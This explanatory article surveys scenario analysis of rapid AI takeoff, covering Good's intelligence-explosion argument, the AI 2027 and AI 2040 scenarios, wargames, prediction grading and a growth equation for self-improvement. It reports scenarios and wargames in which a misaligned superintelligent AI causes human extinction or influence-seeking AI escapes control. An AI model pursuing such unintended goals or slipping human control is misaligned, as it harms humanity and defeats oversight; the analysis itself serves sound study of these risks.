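# Scenario analysis of rapid, self-reinforcing AI transitions and their irreversibility

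## What scenarios, feedback loops and irreversibility are

Scenario analysis of rapid AI transitions studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, how quickly that might happen, and whether people could reverse the change afterwards. Analysts call this period takeoff. The subject has become practical because AI systems now do part of the work of producing better ones, so progress can contribute to further progress. Its method comes from military and corporate planning, and much of its vocabulary for thresholds and permanence comes from climate science.

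### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states how likely an event is or when to expect it, such as "There is a 50 percent chance that AI will match human researchers by 2032." A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go. In one such scenario, a company automates its research, a rival government finds out, and the company must choose between slowing down and losing its lead. The author may or may not give the scenario a probability. The exact sequence will nearly always be improbable because it combines many uncertain events, but a planner can still learn from it which choices would matter and when they would arise.

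Herman Kahn and his associates at RAND, an American research organisation, brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to persuade the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), Kahn described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and denied that it was a predictive device. It was useful because it made the analyst work through details and interactions that are easy to skip in an abstract discussion. Kahn conceded that scenarios may be of little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

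The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who ran its planning group, had lost faith in forecasts because they usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they work in most years but fail at the big shifts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, cites five prominent economic forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 percent. By Wack's account, which describes his own group's success, Shell's scenarios prepared its managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Wack also changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sense of a path to a picture of a future state, however the world might get there. Takeoff scenarios need Kahn's sense because the order and speed of events are in dispute.

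Kahn and Wack both refused to assign probabilities to scenarios, and planners have argued about it ever since. According to Millett, opponents of probabilities argue that numbers imply a precision nobody has, and that a team can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Millett had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, mostly with a method that calculates probabilities. He replies that people drift towards the scenarios they find attractive, and that having to assign probabilities makes them examine the likely ones too and explain their reasoning.

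Forecasters disagree widely about the probabilities for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, compare forecasts for AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. Prediction markets and models based on hardware trends centred on the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the same survey had given a year before. The researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for what is plausible and consequential without waiting for agreement on the odds, as defence planners do for a possible attack. The advice is sound up to a point, but preparation costs money, and a government that cannot prepare for everything still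 has to judge likelihood when it sets its budget.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which an output returns as an input. A reinforcing loop enlarges a change, and a damping loop shrinks it. A thermostat is part of a damping loop because it switches off the heating when the room warms, which lets the room cool again. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker creates a reinforcing loop because it picks up the speaker's sound, which the amplifier sends back through the speaker louder.

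A reinforcing loop does not always run away. In audio feedback, a sound that returns slightly weaker on each pass lingers and then dies out, while one that returns stronger grows into a howl until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. The outcome depends on how much of the change returns on each pass and how high the limit is.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method halves the compute required, the same chips can produce a system that would previously have taken twice as many. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, including by searching for more efficient training methods. In the AI feedback loop, a better AI system does more research, the research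 raises algorithmic efficiency, and the higher efficiency yields a still better system from the same compute.

Other forces slow the same chain. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more effort. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites drug development, where every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether AI research can outpace this effect.

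Part of the loop already exists. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. Salvaggio doubts that AI can complete the loop. Computers can check code automatically, and AI developers train their models heavily on tasks of this kind, but there is no automatic check for choosing what to investigate. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers that had been submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but were not yet public. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not use feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio uses the microphone and speaker to illustrate a different danger, that a system fed only its own output degrades into noise.

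This objection counts against a loop with no people in it. Human researchers at AI companies still supply the judgement that the agents in the experiment lacked, and a loop that includes people can also reinforce itself, though more slowly. It is therefore worth watching closely how much of the research AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues call the extent to which AI systems speed up research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability.

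### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The claim that such a loop would run away goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1962) imagined a machine as intelligent as a baby Newton, which people could educate, teach its own construction, and ask to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, with giant strides every month. The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, whose abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It runs as follows:

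1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

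Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Good's machine is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher bar in *The Singularity* (2010), requiring a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

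Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition. If humans designed the machine, and it is a better designer than any human, then it can design something better than itself. The argument depends mainly on step 4, the claim that a machine able to design better machines must set off an explosion. One improved machine is not enough for that, because an explosion needs the gains to continue without shrinking away. Later sections test this step.

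Chalmers argues that if a machine is more intelligent than its human designers by some margin, it can build a second machine that exceeds it by at least as much, and the second can build a third. Enough such steps lead to superintelligence, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention interrupts the series. The argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, describes it as the argument's most crucial assumption, and notes that it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish.

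A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the last of these. If every generation improves on the one before by 10 percent, the forty-ninth stands at more than a hundred times the starting level, and a hundredfold is one threshold for superintelligence that Chalmers suggests. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, which is Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns, then the whole endless series comes to an improvement of about 21 percent. In both cases machines design better machines for ever, and steps 1 to 3 hold. Only the first case explodes. (The percentages also presuppose a scale on which to measure intelligence, and Chalmers grants that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another.)

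Good's feedback loop starts when a machine surpasses every human at everything. With present-day AI, the loop starts earlier, when systems that are very good at some parts of AI research and poor at others begin to automate it, and it strengthens as they take over more of the work. Analysts therefore have a gradual build-up to examine as well as the moment when a machine first overtakes its designers.

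### Fast, self-reinforcing and irreversible

The word "explosion" suggests a change that is fast, feeds on itself and cannot be undone. These are separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Climate scientists have had to distinguish these properties, and their definitions work well for AI. The *Annex VII Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines an abrupt change as one substantially faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. For AI, the natural baseline is the pace of progress when humans did all the research. Even in the IPCC's definitions, the properties are easy to merge. The entry for abrupt *climate* change in the IPCC's *Annex I* also requires the change to persist for at least a few decades, which is a condition about duration rather than speed.

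A self-reinforcing change can be slow. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, with each gain adding to the base for the next, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. World population growth was strongly self-reinforcing, since more people have more children, yet the total took 75 years to multiply by two and a half, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating trend to an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100, perhaps with a decline afterwards. Thorstad argues that a loop's past acceleration does not guarantee that it will keep accelerating through many further orders of magnitude. The population example does not show that AI will also level off, because the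 forces that slowed population growth have no obvious counterpart in software.

The other two cases involve oil. Oil prices jumped in 1973 and fell back in the 1980s, a fast change that later reversed. An oil field that a company pumps at a steady rate for fifty years empties slowly, without a feedback loop, and will not refill on any time scale that matters to people.

The IPCC calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than that. The term needs a time scale because a thirty-year setback, though brief for a species, is permanent for a government. The reference to natural processes fits AI less well, because nothing in nature would undo an AI transition. Its reversibility depends on whether people would still have the means and the power to undo it, and on how long they might lack them. Analysts use the term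 "lock-in" for a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to change for a very long time.

The three properties can still affect one another. A fast change leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, so speed can help make a change permanent. But a change can also be irreversible without a feedback loop. For example, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Irreversible changes are not always harmful, and some, such as the eradication of smallpox, are meant to be irreversible.

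An analyst of an AI transition must therefore answer a series of questions, each of which needs its own evidence. Does the feedback loop accelerate, or do its gains shrink with each pass? If it accelerates, how fast does it run, and how far does it get before it meets a limit? Can people undo the result, and within what time? If they cannot, how bad would the result be?

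## How scenarios of an AI transition are built

Every scenario of an AI transition makes assumptions about whether the feedback loop in AI research accelerates and how soon it meets limits, even if the author doesn't argue for them. For example, a story in which a company automates its research in March and has superintelligence by December assumes that the loop accelerates and meets no early limit. How much weight these assumptions deserve depends on how the author arrived at them. Some analysts list the main uncertainties and work through the combinations. Others write a single story in as much detail as they can, or observe people playing the roles of governments and companies.

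### Working through the combinations

Morphological analysis is a way of laying out every combination of a set of uncertainties and then discarding the ones that contradict themselves. Planners use it for problems with many interacting parts that resist equations. A small case shows the steps:

1. Choose the dimensions, meaning the things that could turn out differently. Suppose there are five: the speed of takeoff, the share of AI research that AI systems do, the number of leading developers, who directs those developers, and how reliably people can control the systems.
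2. List the values that each dimension can take. Takeoff could be slow, moderate or fast, and AI systems could do little of the research, about half of it or nearly all. With three values for every dimension, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations.
3. Compare the values two at a time and strike out pairs that could not occur together. Five dimensions form ten pairs of dimensions, and each of these contains nine pairs of values, so the analyst has 90 pairs to check.

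Ruling out one pair of values removes many combinations. If the analyst decides that a fast takeoff cannot happen while AI systems do little of the research, that fixes two dimensions and leaves three free, which removes 27 combinations. The analyst might remove another 27 by ruling out a slow takeoff in which AI systems do nearly all the research, on the view that automated research must make takeoff fast. But whether it does is the question in dispute, and ruling out this pair assumes an answer before any scenario is built. The check works well for removing logical contradictions. If the analyst also uses it to remove combinations that contradict a theory, all the remaining scenarios will agree with that theory.

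*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied the method to advanced AI with 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, competition between states and corporate safety standards. Its table lists 46 values (the text gives 47), which can be combined in 15,116,544 ways. The researchers used a survey, whereas studies of this kind usually rely on one small group of experts meeting in person. The survey asked people to rate each value separately for impact and likelihood, and received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. Respondents included staff of AI companies, academics, and analysts in defence and intelligence. The researchers recruited partly through AI safety forums and conferences on existential risk, so the sample probably leans towards people who already worried about AI.

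The takeoff ratings are averages on a scale from 0 to 1. "Uncontrolled" means ability rises unexpectedly and too fast for institutions to adjust, and "competitive" means governments and companies are pursuing advanced AI and expect rapid change.

| Kind of takeoff | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
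| Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Respondents rated the impact of a fast takeoff highest of all the values, just ahead of an AI arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). They thought a fast takeoff less likely than either moderate version but more likely than a slow one. A government that prepared only for the most likely speed would be unprepared for the speed they expected to have the greatest impact.

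The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages. The ratings for the four takeoff speeds add up to 1.88, but probabilities could add up to at most 1 because a takeoff can have only one speed.

Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of values by averaging their ratings, which makes this problem worse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. Averaging hides the fact that adding a condition can make a scenario less likely but never more likely. If the ratings were probabilities, the pair could not exceed 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

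Kilian and colleagues then ran 1,120 scored pairs through a clustering algorithm, which sorts similar numbers into as many groups as its user requests. (The 46 values form only 981 pairs across different dimensions, so some of the 1,120 must be duplicates or combine two values of one dimension, which the consistency check should have removed.) They settled on four groups, decided what kind of future each represented, and wrote a scenario for each. In the mildest, "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than forty years. In the most severe, "Emergence", an arms race leads to a fast takeoff in an Asian state before 2042.

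The survey is also out of date. Its respondents rated arrival in 20 to 40 years most likely (0.66) and arrival within 20 years least likely (0.42), whereas many of the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues compare now centre on the 2030s.

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses a simpler design. The think tank says its staff began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned those into yes-or-no questions. The questions include whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least twenty countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers, and ruling out one combination of answers to two of the questions removes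 128 of them.

One exclusion removed every future in which the US and China race without AI research automation, on the reasoning that AI would not become a national security priority without the gains from automation. This political forecast is doubtful, since governments can also race because they expect automation. Another exclusion concerned a combination of three answers: one developer leads all others by a year, American developers lead China by less than a year, and no international agreement exists. Together, these leave no country where the leader could be based except China, and the staff did not assume a Chinese leader. A check that compares only two answers at a time could miss this contradiction.

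The staff also discarded futures in which powerful open models, which anyone can download, exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered these futures less useful to policymakers, but not unlikely. Earlier, they had dropped a factor that matters more for a study of takeoff, a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. They thought it mattered mostly because it raised the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. As a result, they did not use the speed of this last stretch as one of the questions for building the scenarios.

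The staff sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, drafted a year-by-year story for each, and consulted 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The first drafts assumed that a state-backed race between the US and China would end in acute conflict. After the experts objected, the staff added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff) with two endings each. They are ordered by whether automating AI research makes progress fast and whether one developer dominates. The staff considered giving probabilities but decided against it.

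The paired endings are the best feature of the set because each pair isolates one uncertainty. In Plateau, a company called FrontierAI stakes its future in 2027 on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors pull out, and useful but limited AI spreads through ordinary life. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research group removes its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and nobody can recall the copies. Because the endings share everything up to the training run, they show how much depends on whether more compute still improves ability. They also show that an irreversible step can occur even in a scenario named Plateau.

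Governments now publish their own scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four, from stalled to accelerated progress. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) followed in July with five, ranging from a takeoff to slower progress and less disruption than expected (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). GO-Science wants departments to test their policies against the same futures, though its *AI Scenarios 2030* warns that the real future may mix elements of all five. A policy that works under both stalled progress and takeoff is clearly worth having, but many policies work under only one, and for those a minister still has to judge how likely each scenario is.

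All these sets start from a combination of values, which describes a state of the world but not the route to it. That is a scenario in Wack's sense. The analyst still has to supply the order and timing of events, which matter most in a fast transition.

### Writing one story in detail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, starts from the sequence of events. It describes a superhuman AI arriving within about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, worked out the content with three colleagues, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it readable. The team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then asked what would follow and wrote the next, continuing this way to the end. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the whole process. They also drew on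 about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its first such system, Agent-1, takes 200 times as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Over 2026, AI takes on more of the coding. By the spring of 2027, OpenBrain has a system that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen one of the company's models. Research inside OpenBrain speeds up, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. When the company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, the story splits into two endings, both irreversible. In the "race" ending, the company continues development and humanity does not survive. The authors finished this ending first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly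 the same starting point. There, the company slows down in time to avoid extinction, but a few people gain enormous and lasting power.

Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a forecast that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode was a defensible choice of year for the scenario, but it can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 18 percent to 2027, 14 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029, 8 percent to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 82 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives in some other year, and the cumulative probability does not pass 50 percent until 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman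 programmer that the scenario dates to early 2027.

Their next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation instead. In it, the US and China agree to hold back AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander calls it a wish list in his introduction, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told reporters that the aim was to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

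Kokotajlo explained the deal in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. It rests on four principles:

- Buy time, by forbidding a runaway intelligence explosion while allowing steadier progress.
- Make AI research fully transparent, so that outsiders can check what companies are doing and which values they build into their systems.
- Spread AI widely, so that no company or government has abilities far beyond everyone else's.
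- Keep the progress reversible, by destroying the data centres built under the deal if the deal collapses.

The last principle addresses a problem that the slowdown itself would create. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, so if the agreement failed after several years, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute. The intelligence explosion would then be faster than the one the agreement had prevented. Delay alone could therefore make the eventual transition harder to control.

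In this slowdown scenario, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and development pauses there while researchers work on how to make more powerful systems safe. The economy still grows by about 85 percent a year at one point, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

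Critics have called the format selective optimism because an optimistic forecast mixes what its author expects with what its author wants, and the reader cannot tell which is which. For example, the story ends with people handing control of the world to AI systems in 2040. This ending could be the authors' ideal, the best outcome they think achievable, or a date they chose because people would accept it more readily. The critics also object to the focus on a race with China. They expect AI to disrupt politics inside both countries so badly that both governments become cautious, and they fear that a plan built around a race will encourage one.

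Larsen answered that a supplement marks which elements are aspirational and which are realistic. He added that Washington already thinks in terms of a race, so a plan has to start from that view. Kokotajlo also rejected the criticism that the authors had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically, and pointed to his record of published predictions. He has moved some way towards the critics on domestic politics, telling Rodriguez and Cox that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

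The stated odds of 5 to 20 percent do more than the supplement to prevent misunderstanding, because a reader who has seen them is unlikely to mistake the story for a prediction. The critics are right about the format, though, since few readers will consult a supplement.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more technical objection. The reader argued that control over data centres would not help if researchers, free to publish, found an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that full transparency would then speed up the disaster. Kokotajlo replied that the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning researchers from discussing certain ideas would damage public understanding of the risks. The dispute depends on how much compute superintelligence needs. If it needs very little, a deal whose verification relies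 on large data centres cannot hold.

### Playing it out

In a wargame, people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems, deciding what each does next, while an organiser rules on the consequences. Scenario writers use wargames because a single author tends to make every actor as reasonable or foolish as the plot requires, while players pursuing their own goals will think of moves the author did not.

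The AI Futures Project reports on its *About Us* page that it has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists. Each game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer, China has stolen it, and research is accelerating on both sides. The group starts there because it considers that month the last point at which its story is close to a robust prediction, after which governments may do extreme things.

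No two games went the same way, but most ended with superintelligence. Every game had cyberattacks, some had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated to a third world war. In some games, governments failed to pay attention and lost power to the leading company. The AI did what people intended in some games and was misaligned in others.

These results are a poor basis for estimating odds. The group gives no counts for most of the outcomes, and counts would help little because the games are not independent trials of the future. They all start from the assumption that the superhuman programmer exists and the theft has happened, and the organisers' rules determine how quickly AI improves from there. If superintelligence arrives by the end of a game, that is not evidence that the feedback loop accelerates, because the designers assumed that it does. The players also know that nothing real is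 at stake, and many come from circles that already think about these dangers.

*AI 2027* draws on its authors' games, and those games start from a situation in *AI 2027*. If the scenario and the games agree, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because both reflect the same group's view of the world.

The games are better evidence of how people might act than of how AI systems might. When players who know how Congress or an AI company works repeatedly let the leading company take over, they have identified a plausible way for governments to fail, however likely or unlikely it is. If players in every game use cyberattacks, defences against them are probably worth building early.

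### Why detail costs probability

A scenario's probability falls quickly as events are added. If a scenario has ten turning points and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. With twenty turning points, the chance is about 1 percent. Yet readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely because it is easier to picture, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "China steals the model in early 2027 and the US responds by taking control of its AI companies" sounds more convincing than "the US takes control of its AI companies", although the second must be at least as likely because it is true whenever the first is.

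A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is unlikely to happen exactly as written, so it is a poor fit for reading as prophecy. *AI 2027* describes its story as one of many possible futures and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. The lack of certainty is a weaker objection to learning from the scenario. Many of its events depend on how fast AI improves, so they would tend to occur together or not at all. The main claim can also hold even if the exact sequence does not. For example, if China never stole anything and superintelligence arrived in 2028, the story would be wrong in its details but right in its warning.

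Vague scenarios avoid the drawbacks of detail, but they can't be shown to be wrong. For example, "AI progress accelerates and competition intensifies" would fit almost any year since 2022. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers partly so that others can check them later.

A published scenario can also alter the events it describes. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance. If a warning leads governments to slow AI down, a correct forecast will look like a false alarm. A story about a race can also help cause one by convincing each side that the other is racing. *AI 2040* depends on this kind of influence, since it was published to get governments to act on it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have dealt with part of the problem by making their numerical forecasts, since August 2026, conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A political slowdown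 would no longer count against such a forecast, but nobody could grade the forecast either, because its condition would not have been met.

### *AI 2027* against events

The authors published their first assessment in February 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they asked how fast reality had moved compared with the story, with 100 percent meaning exactly on schedule. Their overall figure for the quantitative predictions was about 65 percent. They judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule. In August they returned to the question in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Some of the clearer hits and misses from the two assessments are these:

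| What *AI 2027* described | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85 percent on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading US company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
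| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, on one index |
| China merges its AI projects and puts acquiring compute first in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, superintelligence would arrive after 51 months, in the middle of 2029. The authors expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so in February they moved the whole takeoff back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

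The rise from 65 percent to 70–90 percent may overstate how much progress sped up, because the August figure leaves out some older predictions on which progress had been slow, including the software test in the table. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. In February, averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent, but 7 of them concerned compute, so the authors averaged over categories instead. To their credit, they explained this choice, which gave a lower and less flattering number.

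The prediction most relevant to the feedback loop is also among the hardest to grade. In the story, AI speeds up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Its authors have since lowered their estimate of the factor at the story's start, so their estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their original one for the start of that year. They could not measure the factor well at either date.

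The scenario's authors grade their own predictions, so an outside check is useful. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), compiled by a reader of the scenario, follows 53 predictions. After a year, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. Another 13 were labelled "emerging", though they had not happened yet, and 9 were not yet testable. So about half were on track or better, and about a quarter had definitely come true.

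This is a good record for a scenario with so many dated predictions, but it covers the easier part. Predictions up to mid-2026 mostly required extending existing trends in coding, revenue and spending. Events have not tested the claims that made the scenario famous, which concern what happens once AI does most of the research. Two of the clearest misses were China's response and the level of public attention. A model of AI progress is little help in predicting how governments and the public will react, but whether anyone can steer or reverse a transition depends on both.

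Forecasters who expected a slower transition have mostly been moving their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on hardware trends. For example, surveyed researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between one survey and the next. The direction of this shift is more reliable than any of the dates, which vary widely with the definition and method used.

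Forecasts for a single year have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88 percent on the software test by the end of 2025. It scored 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. Events have unfolded more slowly than *AI 2027* projected, but the slower long-range forecasts have been moving towards it. That is a reason to take its general direction seriously and to distrust any plan that treats the slower forecasts as the cautious choice.

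### Using forecasts to organise scenarios

In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues found weaknesses in every method of forecasting AGI. Survey answers shift by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question is worded, even when the definition stays the same. Standard benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Few long-range forecasts have come due, so there is little record to judge forecasters by, and few independent researchers have tested the most influential forecasting models. They also found that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, so better data may not resolve their disagreement.

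Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a single date to plan around. Forecasts help governments decide which scenarios need a plan, including short timelines that officials would rather not think about. Each plan should then have triggers, which are observable results, fixed in advance, that call for an agreed action, so that the evidence determines which plan takes effect. In one of their examples, any plan that assumes a long timeline would need revision once AI systems automate more than half of AI research.

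They also recommend asking for conditional forecasts, which give one probability of an event if a proposed law passes and another if it does not. These would help a minister decide whether to support the law, while a single forecast of 20 percent doesn't show whether the law would change the probability to 10 percent or 30. A story with two endings has the same form, since everything up to the branch is fixed and only the decision or the accident differs, but it doesn't include the two probabilities. To estimate them, a forecaster needs a view of what the feedback loop does once it has started, and scenario writers have mostly had to assume one.

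## When a feedback loop sustains its own acceleration

Economists have an equation for when AI research would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but its inputs are uncertain.

### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain why growth had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers kept rising. Applied to AI, it reads:

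rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower values account for duplicated work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to efficiency every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

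With a fixed human staff, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. If AI does the research, the labour supply grows along with efficiency:

1. The amount of AI labour is the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research.
2. Putting C × A in place of L gives a rate of improvement of δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
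3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, or percentage improvement per year, which is δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. If compute is fixed, only A changes. The growth rate then rises with A if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

Analysts usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If efficiency doubles more than once, the AI workforce more than doubles too, and the next doubling comes sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, makes the same substitution but uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.

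Suppose that β = 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. The times in months are then:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 | 4 | 7 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 | 4 | 13.9 |
| All ten together | 23 | 40 | 81 |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and all ten take two years. At r = 0.8, each takes 15 percent more time than the one before, and all ten take nearly seven years, so a modest difference in r more than triples the total time.

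r determines whether growth speeds up, and β affects how much. The example slightly overstates the acceleration, because with β = 1 an r of 1.2 requires λ = 1.2, and Jones allowed λ to be at most 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the ten doublings take about 30 months.

Good's argument that better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion holds only if r is above 1, which Good gave no reason to believe. Thorstad objects that the case for an explosion rests on undersupported assumptions about growth. The main assumption is about the value of r, which researchers can try to measure.

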